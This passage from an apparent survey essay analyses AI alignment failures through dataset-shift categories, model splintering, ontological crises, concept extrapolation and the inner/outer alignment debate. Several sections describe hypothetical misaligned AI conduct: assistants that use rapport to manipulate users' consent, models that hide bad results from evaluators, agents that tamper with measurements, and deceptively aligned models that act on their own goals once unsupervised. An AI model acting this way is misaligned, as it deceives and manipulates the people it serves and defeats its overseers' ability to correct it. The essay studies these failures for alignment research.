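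Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The calendar assistant's owners, for example, can write down a privacy rule and check whether the assistant follows it. But he thinks a one-time solution to alignment is impossible for open-ended systems.

### Fixing a higher-order target

The main reply is that the target can stay fixed at a higher level. "Follow the privacy rule now in force" was the right instruction both before and after the calendar assistant's company changed its rule. If the current norm is part of the input, the concept shift becomes covariate shift. Similarly, the assistant recommending a bar can follow the norms of the place where the user lives. In both cases, the system still has to find out which norms apply, but nobody has to choose a new target for it.

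Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose a more demanding version in *A Matter of Principle*. They argue that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process, because developers owe a justification to everyone their systems affect, including people with different beliefs about value. In their view, the common goal of a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant gives too little guidance and lacks this kind of justification. The principles can vary with the context, but they must always come from a fair process.

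One candidate is the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants behind the veil more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection. The difference came from greater attention to fairness, not from political views or attitudes to risk.

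Großmann finds this approach more plausible than a search for the one correct set of values, but objects that it leaves a similar problem, since people must now agree on what makes a process fair. A fair process can be easier to agree on than the values themselves, which weakens this objection. For example, people who disagree about a law often accept the procedure that produced it.

Norms that the system itself has shifted are a harder test. Suppose that years of convenient service have made most people comfortable with assistants that spend their money without asking. An assistant told to follow current norms may then spend money without asking, and by that standard it is aligned. The same rule turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but here it applies to a whole society. The veil of ignorance would not necessarily help, because people behind it don't know their future positions but keep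 the attitudes that the assistants have encouraged.

Requiring consent has the same weakness. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) imagines an assistant that must get approval before it takes important actions. Over time it builds emotional rapport with its users, who then explicitly approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval no longer shows what they would want without the assistant's influence. Spizzirri thinks specifications fail once they are closed to revision, and favors keeping them open. But if the people who revise the specification trust the assistant because of the same rapport, revision may not correct the problem.

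A higher-order target therefore needs a condition on how people came to hold their views. Kanwal and Tran suggest that AI should influence preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection, that rest on good information and that avoid manipulation. Endorsement alone would be too weak, because Bob the conspiracy theorist might well endorse what happened to him. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* instead emphasizes accountability, with indirect democratic oversight and justifications that affected people can challenge. This could expose a change that nobody chose, if some people notice it and object.

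Another option is to judge the system by the preferences people would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues include this among their eight objectives, but it also gives up improvements in preferences that people might welcome, such as those a good teacher or therapist brings about. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe what the same users would have wanted without AI. Developers could compare them with people who do not use the system, but it may still influence those people indirectly, since they talk to users and live under the same institutions. There will also be fewer non-users as adoption spreads.

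## The view that the target is undefined in some new situations

In some new situations, nobody has ever settled what they want. This differs from a change in a society's norms, which replaces an earlier answer with a new one.

Such cases fall outside the three kinds of shift. Concept shift is a difference between p(y|x) in training and p(y|x) in deployment, and if people have no settled view on x, there is nothing to compare. Covariate shift and label shift don't fit either, because both also assume that x has a right answer.

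In mathematics, a partial function gives an output for only some inputs. Division, for example, has no value when the divisor is zero. On this view, the intended target is also a partial function, with values for familiar situations but none for some unfamiliar ones.

An undefined target is different from a gap in the training data. No training level in the CoinRun experiment had the coin in the middle, but the designers knew what the agent should do in that case. If the target is undefined, even the designers don't know what the agent should do, because no correct answer exists yet.

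Suppose that 10% of the calendar assistant's requests start coming from AI agents that the company runs jointly with a partner firm. Nobody has decided whether such an agent counts as an insider or an outsider, and the assistant shares the calendar with it 70% of the time. The other requests keep their old mix and contribute 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 to the average gap. The joint agents contribute 0.1 × |0.70 − t|, where t is the intended rate of sharing, which has no value until the company chooses one. Until then, the total could be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.106, and testing cannot narrow that range.

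### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term "model splintering" in 2020. A model here is a way of describing the world through certain features. It splinters when people or AI systems move to a new model in which the old features, or the goals that depend on them, no longer have a clear meaning.

One of his examples comes from physics. The ideal gas law describes a gas by its pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and treats all gases alike. The more accurate van der Waals equations differ from gas to gas, so "a liter of gas" at standard temperature and pressure has to be replaced by more specific terms, such as a liter of nitrogen or a liter of oxygen. This is progress for a physicist, but an instruction to fill a room with a certain amount of gas now leaves open which gas to use, and therefore whether anyone in the room can breathe.

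The concept of honor has splintered in a similar way. People in honor cultures often felt that honor was one well-defined thing, but it has since split into reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and credibility, among others. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honor. Even if Homer had correctly labeled thousands of acts as honorable or dishonorable, the labels would not determine which of these things the AI should increase today.

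Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, argue that the problem arises because every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. Before the 20th century, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together, so people could define death by the heart. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. If doctors learn to rebuild brains, the current definition, brain death, will need to change too.

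Armstrong also gives a formal account. A model consists of features, the environments it covers and the probabilities that connect them. A refined model adds features, and a map q takes each new description e back to the old one by leaving the added features out. A reward R* on the new model is a refactoring of the old reward R if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation that the old model covered. The reward splinters if several natural refactorings exist and they disagree about new situations.

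For example, a factory has only red, smooth cubes and blue, furry eggs, and its robot earns 1 point for each red object. The old model records only color, and the new one also records texture. If "red" and "smooth" each equal 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is not, every reward of the form

R* = α × red + (1 − α) × smooth

gives 1 point for each cube and 0 for each egg, whatever the value of α. Now a red, furry cube arrives. It is worth α points, and the robot's past rewards place no limit on α.

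Without the word "natural" in this definition, a rule that rewards every red object except one arbitrarily chosen cube would also count as a refactoring, and every reward would always splinter. Armstrong judges naturalness partly by simplicity and treats splintering as a matter of degree.

### Preferences that more feedback cannot settle

The red, furry cube is an easy case if the factory's owner knows whether color or texture matters. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. More feedback helps with the first kind, as with the coffee robot's owner and the vase. If the preference is underdefined, people have no answer to give, and the system needs another way to resolve the ambiguity.

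Armstrong calls the hard cases morally underdefined situations. In one example, imperfect emulations of human brains on computers might end death, but they might also change people's personalities or lose their memories. He asks what people would sacrifice to avoid a bad version of this future, and whether they would accept a 1% higher risk of human extinction. The stakes can be very large on both sides, so a system that picks an answer arbitrarily could do great harm.

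His favorite historical example is the start of the American Civil War. The US Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but it did not settle whether a president could use force to prevent it. Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it. Lincoln claimed war powers to stop it. Both positions extended existing precedents, so an AI legal adviser trained on every earlier ruling would have had no intended answer to learn.

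When people settle such a question, p(y|x) gets its first value. Concept shift requires an earlier value that changes, so this is not concept shift, although developers need new labels in both cases. Developers can collect those labels immediately after an ordinary change of norms, but in an underdefined case they must wait until people have made up their minds, because labels collected earlier record guesses.

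### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described a related problem almost a decade earlier. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world. An agent whose goal refers to its ontology has an ontological crisis if it adopts a better ontology in which that goal is no longer well defined. In de Blanc's example, programmers define the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

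De Blanc tries to translate the goal. Let U(s) be the value of state s in the old ontology, and let φ(s|s′) be the probability that the new state s′ corresponds to s. The translated goal is

U′(s′) = Σ φ(s|s′) U(s), summed over the old states s

He chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each ontology can simulate the other as accurately as possible. If the agent translates its state into the other ontology, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, the result should match a prediction made directly in the original ontology. The two ontologies should also predict similar observations.

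In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five. In the best of 10 runs, the algorithm matched the two ends with the old ends, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a value of 1 and every other place has a value of 0, as most people would expect.

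A different goal would have had a less obvious translation. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place, the translation method would have given the new middle place a value of about 0.5, but the original goal doesn't determine whether standing in the middle deserves half credit.

An agent can avoid an ontological crisis if its goal refers only to its sensor readings, because the set of possible readings does not change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since people care about the world outside the agent, and the agent may manipulate its sensors. He presents his method as an ad hoc first attempt that takes too much computation for large ontologies. He notes that people have ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values.

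People's target can still be defined when an agent has a crisis. The corridor's designers, for example, might know exactly where they want the agent to stand. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview with Filan, Armstrong said that some old concepts have one clear successor in a new theory and others have several. "Temperature" led both to a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy and to the study of how warm people feel. Someone who asks for a room at a "comfortable temperature" means the feeling, so the target is still defined. The problem is serious when people don't know which successor they care about.

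An agent can also drop a factual concept that has stopped being useful, as biologists dropped the idea of a vital force. But if the agent's goal is to prevent suffering and the concept of suffering doesn't fit its new model, it has to replace the concept rather than drop it, and observations alone do not determine the replacement.

### Wei Dai's argument about human values

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, suggested that human values in general may be unreliable in new situations. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Because they developed in a narrow range of circumstances, Dai thought they probably make sense only in a small fraction of possible situations and may lead to essentially random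 judgments in the rest.

An AI system could take people out of this region while trying to help them. It might give them power and new options faster than their moral thinking can develop. If it searches for whatever people like most, it could in effect be searching for situations where their judgment fails. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Dai gives the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. May the player shut the game down? Does it help to save it first, if the player never plans to resume it? If two copies are running with identical creatures, may the player delete one? Leaving everything running is not a safe default, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

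One respondent answered most of these questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is to irreversibly destroy something unique. Under this principle, the player may delete a duplicate but may not shut down the only copy without saving it. Dai objected that the principle doesn't account for whether the creatures are suffering. A general principle can provide an answer for every new case, but people still have to agree on it.

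Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the paper with the colored spheres, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seems. He expected people's intuitive judgments to be badly wrong in very unfamiliar circumstances. But he argued that people can also reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. Dai accepted that careful discussion might eventually lead people to correct judgments, but thought it could still go wrong for a long time. He added that some false arguments may fool people who reason explicitly, as adversarial examples fool classifiers. Shah agreed on balance, though he considered the evidence less clear than for machines.

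Paul Christiano, one of the developers of learning from human preferences, asked what the analogy adds. He already accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, as judged by idealized versions of themselves that they endorse. He also thought the details of the problem and the available solutions differ from those for security flaws in machine learning. Dai answered that the analogy had changed his estimate of the problem's size. He had thought of human errors as software bugs that appear in rare cases, but now he thought sensible behavior might be the rare case. Christiano saw only a mild disagreement about how important and tractable this problem is compared with others.

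Another participant asked how values could be wrong about themselves. A classifier that calls a cat a dog is wrong because the animal is in fact a cat. If a person's values are the standard, it is unclear what could make that person's judgment of a strange situation wrong. This participant also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien options rather than rank them at random.

Dai replied that some values seem less arbitrary than others. Values learned in childhood about familiar situations seem to deserve more trust than values caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and a random verdict on an alien situation seems more like the second kind. He also suggested that people evaluate their mental models of a situation, so if the situation is too alien to model, they have nothing to evaluate.

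Treating the target as a partial function offers a simpler reply, because it does not require the verdict to be wrong. If the target has no value in some situation, a verdict there carries no information about what the person wants, and a system that uses it as a training label is learning from noise. Indifference is different from having no value, since it means that either option is acceptable. Adding a minor benefit to one option can help to distinguish the two cases, because an indifferent person will then prefer that option, while a person with no settled view may remain undecided.

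### A failure in which no human concept has splintered

A critic of Armstrong's account objected to his linking model splintering with distribution shift. If a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs learns to go by color, it will call a white cat a dog. The classifier is still using the same features, and only the pictures have changed. The critic suggested that distribution shift happens to a system, whereas a learning system causes its own splintering when it revises its model.

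Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, since lessons about one problem may apply to the other. The critic answered that it matters for prevention, because developers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by controlling the environment or detecting changes in it, but preventing harmful revisions requires changing the learning system itself. They agreed that the options may be much the same once a system is in trouble. Armstrong was most interested in what the system could do for itself at that point. He later told Filan that all these cases lie on a continuum, from a car painted a new color to a complete change in the theory of the world.

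The objection also matters for classifying cases. A white cat is a case of covariate shift, as CoinRun is, because people already know that a white cat is a cat. Franklin and colleagues use CoinRun as an example of a splintered goal, and they describe splintering as a variation of out-of-distribution behavior. The term therefore covers cases in which only the system's concept has splintered as well as cases in which people's own concept has. The target is undefined only if people's own concept has splintered and they have not decided how to extend it.

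| New situation | Is there an intended answer? | What would settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| A white cat, after training on black cats and white dogs | Yes, and anyone can give it | A few new labels |
| Code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice | Yes, but the engineer cannot give it | A better way to check the code |
| A brain emulation that preserves a person but loses their memories | Perhaps not yet | A decision about what matters |

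### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation, extending a concept or goal to new situations while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes a two-step plan in which the system first keeps every extrapolation of its reward data that is consistent with its training, then picks a safe one. The standard illustration is an image classifier whose training pictures show every lion in a desert and every husky in snow. The classifier could learn to recognize either the animal or the background, because the labels fit both.

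*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) introduces a similar method, DivDis, which learns several hypotheses that fit the labeled data but make different predictions on new inputs. It then uses extra information, such as a few new labels, to choose among them.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding the candidates. In the lion case, the algorithm would train two classifiers on the same labeled pictures, then show them unlabeled ones, including some lions in snow and huskies in the desert. It would find the pictures on which the classifiers already disagree most and train them to disagree more confidently there. Ideally, one classifier comes to recognize the animal and the other the background. A person can then choose between them by labeling a few pictures.

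The unlabeled images help determine which candidates are worth considering. Armstrong explained this to Filan with images of one handwritten digit above another. In training, both digits are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, but every curve in the image would also distinguish the classes. If new images show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If new images combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different candidates become useful.

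Daniels and colleagues tested their method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the type of bird mostly matches the background. Some training pictures break the pattern, which makes the task easier than the lion case. The researchers used labeled test data to decide which classifier to count as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier.

| Method | Correct on birds | Correct on backgrounds | Correct on birds in the hardest group |
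|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% disagreement | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, assuming at least 50% disagreement | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The last version's lead over DivDis on birds is within the variation between runs, but its lead on backgrounds is much larger. The percentages in the names are assumptions about how often the two concepts differ in the new data, and they strongly affect performance. On six datasets in which the concepts matched completely in training, the 10% version did best when the true figure was 10%. The 50% version did best when it was 50% or more, but poorly below that. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also finds that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the data distribution.

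In a test closer to AI oversight, the method had to tell real successes from cases where an agent had tampered with the measurements. It came within 1 percentage point of the best existing method on one dataset, and on the other it clearly beat the baselines but not the best method. Daniels and colleagues also warn that classifiers may learn to disagree about features unrelated to either concept.

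These results concern targets that are defined but unknown to the system. Daniels and colleagues define concept extrapolation as recovering a human concept C, which is a total function that assigns a label to every possible input. Every accuracy figure in the table depends on right answers that people already had. Such figures could not measure success on an undefined target, because there would be no right answers to score the system against.

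### Choosing without a right answer

If nobody can say which extrapolation is right, the second step of the plan needs something other than a label. Armstrong suggests acting conservatively across the candidates, for example by averaging them, as in CoinRun. For broader values, he proposes adding the logarithms of the candidate scores, which penalizes outcomes that are terrible by any one of them.

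Suppose one outcome scores 10 under one extrapolation and 0.1 under another, while a second outcome scores 4 under both. Averaging the scores gives 5.05 and 4, so the first outcome wins. Adding the logarithms of the scores ranks the outcomes the same way as multiplying the scores, which gives 1 and 16, so the second outcome wins. Armstrong considers the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives undefined for people who have never worked it out. But most answers they might give would lead neither to a world without art nor to a world without people, so a system can avoid both without knowing the exact figure.

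Filan objected that some extrapolations are exact opposites. If a person wants a high bank balance now, one extrapolation might keep that wish while another reverses it once some irrelevant counter reaches a certain number. After that, the two extrapolations agree on nothing, and no mixture can satisfy both. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such a reversal unless the person's behavior gives evidence for it. He also called the conservative mixture a placeholder and accepted that it works badly for directly opposed values.

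His reply handles arbitrary reversals better than real moral conflicts. Shutting down the game with the sentient creatures and keeping it running are also opposites, but people can give serious reasons for each. A mixture works if both values can be partly satisfied, as with art and lives, but it doesn't settle what the system should do when it must choose one of two incompatible actions.

Armstrong does not think that human values have a true essence for an AI system to discover. He cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extrapolation, although it went well beyond what the phrase's writers intended. However, the people who call it a success already believe in equal voting rights, and Armstrong grants that people tend to decide in retrospect which of their earlier values were the true ones.

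### Telling an undefined target from an unknown one

The intended target is what the relevant people want, so it can be undefined even if every case in this section has a right answer. Moral realists may hold that every case does, because they believe that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks. The remaining question is what evidence could show that people have no settled view.

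Disagreement between people is not enough to make the target undefined. Suppose 100 people judge the same case under two different descriptions, and 50 approve each time. If the same 50 approve both times, people disagree but their views are stable, so p(y|x) is 0.5. If everyone answered at random, only about 25 people would approve both times, and the 50% approval rate would not reflect anyone's settled preference.

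Answers can also reverse because a description leaves something out. In 2026, Armstrong adapted the story in which Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped. He described the bird to Claude Fable 5 only as a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow", omitting the word "chicken", which would have settled the matter, and the model concluded that it was human. Even complete descriptions can mislead, since people may judge the same treatment differently when given its survival rate rather than its death rate. A fair test would therefore give people all the facts and both descriptions together, then check whether the order or emphasis still changes their answers.

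Armstrong told Filan that people's feelings about equality depend heavily on how someone tells the story, so that almost any behavior can seem fair or unfair. If people's judgments still depended on the telling after they had compared the versions, that would suggest the target is undefined in those cases. But his remark is an informal observation, and people might settle on a stable view once they noticed the effect.

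To test whether the target is defined in a new situation, separate groups could discuss it with the same facts and plenty of time. If they reached different conclusions and kept them after hearing each other's reasons, the target would look undefined for the population as a whole, even if each group had settled its own view. But more time might still bring them to agree, so their disagreement could never be conclusive. Agreement wouldn't settle the question either, because a group that spends a month discussing brain emulations may discover what its members wanted all along or form a preference that none of them had before, and the final vote could be the same either way.

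## The view that shift categories miss what makes a failure one of alignment

Covariate, label and concept shift describe the situations a system encounters and what people want in them, but not what the system is trying to do. Some alignment researchers consider this a serious omission, because two systems can fail under the same shift for different reasons.

### Whether every failure is a shift by definition

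Daniel Dewey, in *My understanding of the alignment problem*, expects two main problems as AI models become more capable. In evaluation breakdown, a model's behavior becomes too sophisticated for its evaluators to understand fully, so it can earn good ratings by hiding bad results. In high-level distribution shift, the basic workings of the world stay the same but the broader circumstances change. A model can then remain competent while doing something very different from what people intended, such as continuing to maximize a company's profit during a national emergency.

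Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that high-level distribution shift explains very little. If an agent caused no catastrophe in training, any catastrophe it causes later is a distribution shift by definition. Everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept doesn't narrow anything down. Ngo compared this kind of explanation, in an analogy he called unfair, to explaining dangerous human behavior by saying that people now live in different places from their ancestors. Most dangerous behavior does happen in those new places, but the danger comes from human cognition. The skills and goals that make humans dangerous to other species developed in the ancestral environment and then led people to change their surroundings.

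Ngo also imagined a model whose environment never changes, but which becomes more intelligent during training until it realizes that it could turn against its developers. Dewey thought this case also fits his two categories. Either the evaluators fail to recognize the new behavior as harmful, or training never covers the situations in which it appears. An earlier version may have behaved well in those situations, but that doesn't guarantee that a later one will.

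Ngo is right that it is almost uninformative to say only that a shift occurred. Deployment always differs from training in some respect, even if only the date, so p′(x) differs from p(x) for successful systems as well as failed ones. Someone who explains a failure by covariate shift makes two more specific claims, that the right answers stayed the same and that the system would have behaved well without a particular change in the inputs. Either claim could be false, and in CoinRun the experimenters could check the second by moving the coin.

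Plaut likewise defends his framework as directly testable. Researchers can test whether good behavior in one situation carries over to another, but they cannot directly observe an agent's "true internal goal", which he says may not even be a coherent concept. He does not count every failure as misgeneralization. He says the technical problems behind privacy concerns seem largely unrelated to distribution shift. He grants that adding more agents is a distribution shift, but he still excludes harm from their interaction if each agent's own behavior stays safe.

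Testing such claims requires knowing what the training data covered. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) argues that the usual division of inputs into those inside and outside the training distribution is too coarse, because it ignores how far outside an input is. A commenter on that post had asked researchers for a couple of years how to tell which inputs are outside the distribution for a large language model, and still knew of no good way. Ngo's objection is therefore stronger for language models than for CoinRun, where anyone can list what the training levels had in common.

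### A wrong concept and a lucky balance

Nate Soares (2023), in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, describes two AIs that seem to be trying to make people happy. In training, both tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people who need it. The first AI cares about happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it puts each person in a separate cell and keeps them on opiates. The second AI never cared about happiness, but its several other desires, such as for energy and memory, happened to balance in a way that made people happy. In deployment the balance breaks down, and the AI uses most of the universe for things that involve little happiness.

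Both cases are covariate shift. People would have rejected either outcome all along, and each AI causes it only because new abilities and circumstances put it in situations training did not contain. But Soares says the solutions are quite different. With the first AI, developers need to make its concept match theirs even in extreme cases they cannot reach themselves. With the second, they need to get it to care about one particular concept at all.

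Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is a misleading word for the first case and a worse one for the second. A primate that becomes smarter and invents condoms hardly had a concept of genetic fitness to extend in the wrong direction, and it was never trying to maximize fitness. He also worries that people who lump the two cases together will dismiss both by saying that a smarter AI would surely know what "happy" means. He agrees that it would, but an AI can understand a concept without pursuing it. GPT-4 could already explain in 2023 why drugging isolated people doesn't count.

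Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended the term "misgeneralization". He uses "generalization" as a neutral name for whatever connects the situations in which an AI receives rewards to those in which it later acts. The "mis" means that the result is wrong by the programmer's standard, as when a programmer complains that software did the wrong thing. One reader preferred "malgeneralization" because "misgeneralization" suggests that some way of generalizing is naturally correct, but feared that people would think the new word meant something malicious. Another argued that "misgeneralization" implies nothing about a system's inner workings, because it is the behavioral goal that misgeneralizes, and researchers ascribe that goal to the system to predict what it does.

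These replies concern the word more than the solutions. Another reader addressed the solutions, arguing that both AIs simply have the wrong goal and that having one clear goal differs only in degree from having many small ones. Developers would then have a single problem, getting the right goal into the AI. This correctly describes success but doesn't tell them how to achieve it. Correcting a concept requires examples where it goes wrong, but for the second AI, the same examples might only adjust the balance between its desires in those situations.

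One of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiments classified the cases differently. In his view, the first AI still does well on its training objective, so its developers specified the wrong objective, and only the second AI misgeneralizes. This assumes the reward function would count the drugged prisoners as happy. If it would not, both AIs score badly and both misgeneralize. The classification therefore depends on what the reward would be in a situation that never came up in training.

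How much the difference matters in practice depends on how AIs with strange desires behave in new situations. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks such AIs might be reliable enough for real use even outside their training distribution, and he is more optimistic about this than Soares. But he thinks relying on this is extremely dangerous with AIs smarter than humans.

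### Failures already present in training

Some failures involve no shift. A calendar assistant that learned from careless annotators makes the same mistake in training and in deployment. Dewey's evaluation breakdown is more worrying because even careful evaluators may be unable to see what is wrong. He compares it to a company that uses its greater resources and expertise to keep regulators uninformed. More training on the same evaluations would make such a system better at earning approval, and a test using the same evaluators would not detect the problem.

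Rare failures can also be part of the training distribution without appearing in the training record. Suppose that a model causes serious harm in one conversation out of a million, and its developer checks 100,000 conversations of exactly the kind that users will have. The chance of finding no serious harm is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

If users then hold 100 million conversations, about 100 will cause serious harm, even though neither p(x) nor p(y|x) has changed. Ngo's objection is therefore too strong in one respect. Harm can follow a clean training record without a distribution shift, because the record is only a sample. A single harmful conversation looks the same whether it results from a shift or from a kind of failure that the training sample happened to miss. To tell these causes apart, developers need to estimate how often such conversations would have occurred under training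 conditions, which for very rare harms may take more testing than they can do.

### Inner alignment, outer alignment and robustness

Alignment researchers use their own two categories more often than the statistical ones. Roughly, a system is outer aligned if its training objective captures what people want, and inner aligned if the trained system pursues that objective. These terms seem to locate the fault more precisely than "covariate shift" does, but researchers disagree about which failures belong in each category.

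John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argued that if training fully succeeds, every failure to generalize is an outer failure. Training looks for the policy

π* = argmax E[Σ r(t)], over all policies π

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E is the average over the training distribution. Suppose the trained policy misbehaves in deployment. If it was optimal in training, the training objective and environment gave the highest score to a bad policy, which is an outer failure. If it was not optimal, the training process failed to find the best policy. Only this second possibility leaves room for a true inner failure.

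Wentworth illustrates this with evolution, treating reproductive fitness in the ancestral environment as the training objective. A desire for birth control did not lower fitness when no birth control existed, so he calls it an outer failure. Masturbation was already possible then and presumably lowered fitness slightly, but evolution had not fully optimized it away, so he calls it an inner failure.

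On this definition the CoinRun agent is an outer failure, since running to the wall was practically optimal in training. Ngo objected that training environments never match deployment exactly, so in practice nearly every problem would count as an outer one. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the distinction, replied that outer alignment concerns only the objective function. By his test, an objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it with unlimited data, including all deployment data, would be aligned. "Get the coin" passes this test, because when coins appear in every possible place, only a policy that seeks them is optimal.

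Wentworth answered that unlimited data does not remove the effects of distribution shift, because the policy with the best average performance depends on how often each case occurs. Hubinger thought this did not matter in supervised learning, where a perfect model must label every input correctly, however rare. Wentworth's counterexample is a model that predicts cancer from MRI scans, which do not contain enough information to determine whether a patient has cancer. With unlimited data, identical scans would recur with different outcomes, and the model would have to rely on how often each outcome occurred. If those frequencies differ in deployment, the model makes errors on scans it has already seen.

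The frequency in this example is p(y|x), so the change is concept shift. Hubinger's idealization assumes data on every possible input, which removes the gaps in support that cause failures like CoinRun, but a model trained on that data can still fail if the answers change.

After the discussion, Wentworth concluded that the others were using "inner alignment" for errors of generalization, whether or not the system contains an optimizer. He restated his result in their terms, saying that a system is aligned if its objective is right, training fully optimizes that objective, and the system generalizes without error. On this account, generalization is a problem for every kind of system, including those without goals.

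Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, distinguished objective robustness, capability robustness and inner alignment. A model has objective robustness if the goal it appears to pursue fits its training objective, and capability robustness if it pursues this goal well in new situations. He reserved inner alignment for mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. The CoinRun agent lacks objective robustness, but its failure is one of inner alignment only if it searches in this way. Shah and colleagues also class goal misgeneralization as a robustness failure, because the specification was correct.

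Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, offers several ways to distinguish outer from inner misalignment. One classifies failures by behavior. If a policy does something competent but undesirable in a new setting, the failure is outer if the original reward function would score the behavior highly and inner if it would give a low score. Ngo points out that this works only when the new setting is fairly similar to the original one. In a very different setting, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function, and the classification depends on which one people choose. He therefore also classifies failures by cause, asking whether incorrect training rewards or the policy's inductive biases were mainly responsible, and by cognition, asking whether the policy's final goals match human preferences.

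| Failure | Dataset shift | Wentworth's original definition | Hubinger | Ngo, by behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent ignores a moved coin | Covariate shift | Outer | Objective robustness; inner if the agent is a mesa-optimizer | Inner |
| Assistant copies its annotators' mistakes | None needed | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Model behaves well only under supervision | Covariate shift | Outer if the model was optimal in training | Inner | Inner if the original reward would score the later behavior low |

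Everyone in this dispute could agree on what each system did during and after training and still fill in the table differently. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* suggests deciding explicitly which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. People expect a narrow AI to learn not to kidnap anyone even without training data about kidnapping, so a failure seems to be the training process's fault. With a general AI, they may feel that the reward function should have covered kidnapping.

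The plan behind the two categories is to capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI on it and get the AI to care only about that objective. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects this plan in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. According to a 2023 summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Turner argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

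We can use the statistical categories without settling part of this dispute. To call the CoinRun failure covariate shift, we need to know what the designers wanted on the new screens, but we don't need to decide how their reward function would extend to a setting it was never meant for. But developers can't tell from the statistical label whether to repair the reward, the training data or the training method.

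### Deceptive alignment

In deceptive alignment, the change in the inputs may be very small. Write each input as a pair (r, s), where r is the request and s is 1 if the situation contains signs of supervision and 0 if it does not. People want the same behavior in both cases:

p(y | r, s = 1) = p(y | r, s = 0)

If every training input has s = 1 and many deployment inputs have s = 0, the shift is a covariate shift without shared support. A commenter on Wentworth's post described the extreme case, in which the only difference is an extra digit that is 0 on every training input and 1 on every deployment input. Even this would allow an outer failure by Wentworth's definition, because the objective has become "be aligned during training".

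The CoinRun agent went wrong because it had not learned that the coin mattered. A deceptive model's failure depends on its having learned what the cue means, since it uses the cue to determine whether it can act on its own goal.

Plaut, who judges alignment by behavior, calls the end of supervision a "critical" distribution shift and thinks a wrong goal matters only because it predicts bad behavior later. Ngo's complaint that the danger comes from cognition and not from the environment is strongest in this case, because a model with the intended goal could notice the same cue that supervision had ended and carry on as before. Hubinger's scheme likewise treats deception as a problem of intent, since the model is trying to do the wrong thing.

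The failure requires both the goal and the cue, since the deceptive model would do no harm if supervision never ended. Which one to call the cause depends partly on what developers can change. Constant supervision is impractical, so they have more reason to work on the goal. Plaut himself accepts that a system that tries to be safe and fails differs significantly from one that isn't trying, and he offers his framework as a complement to talk of goals.

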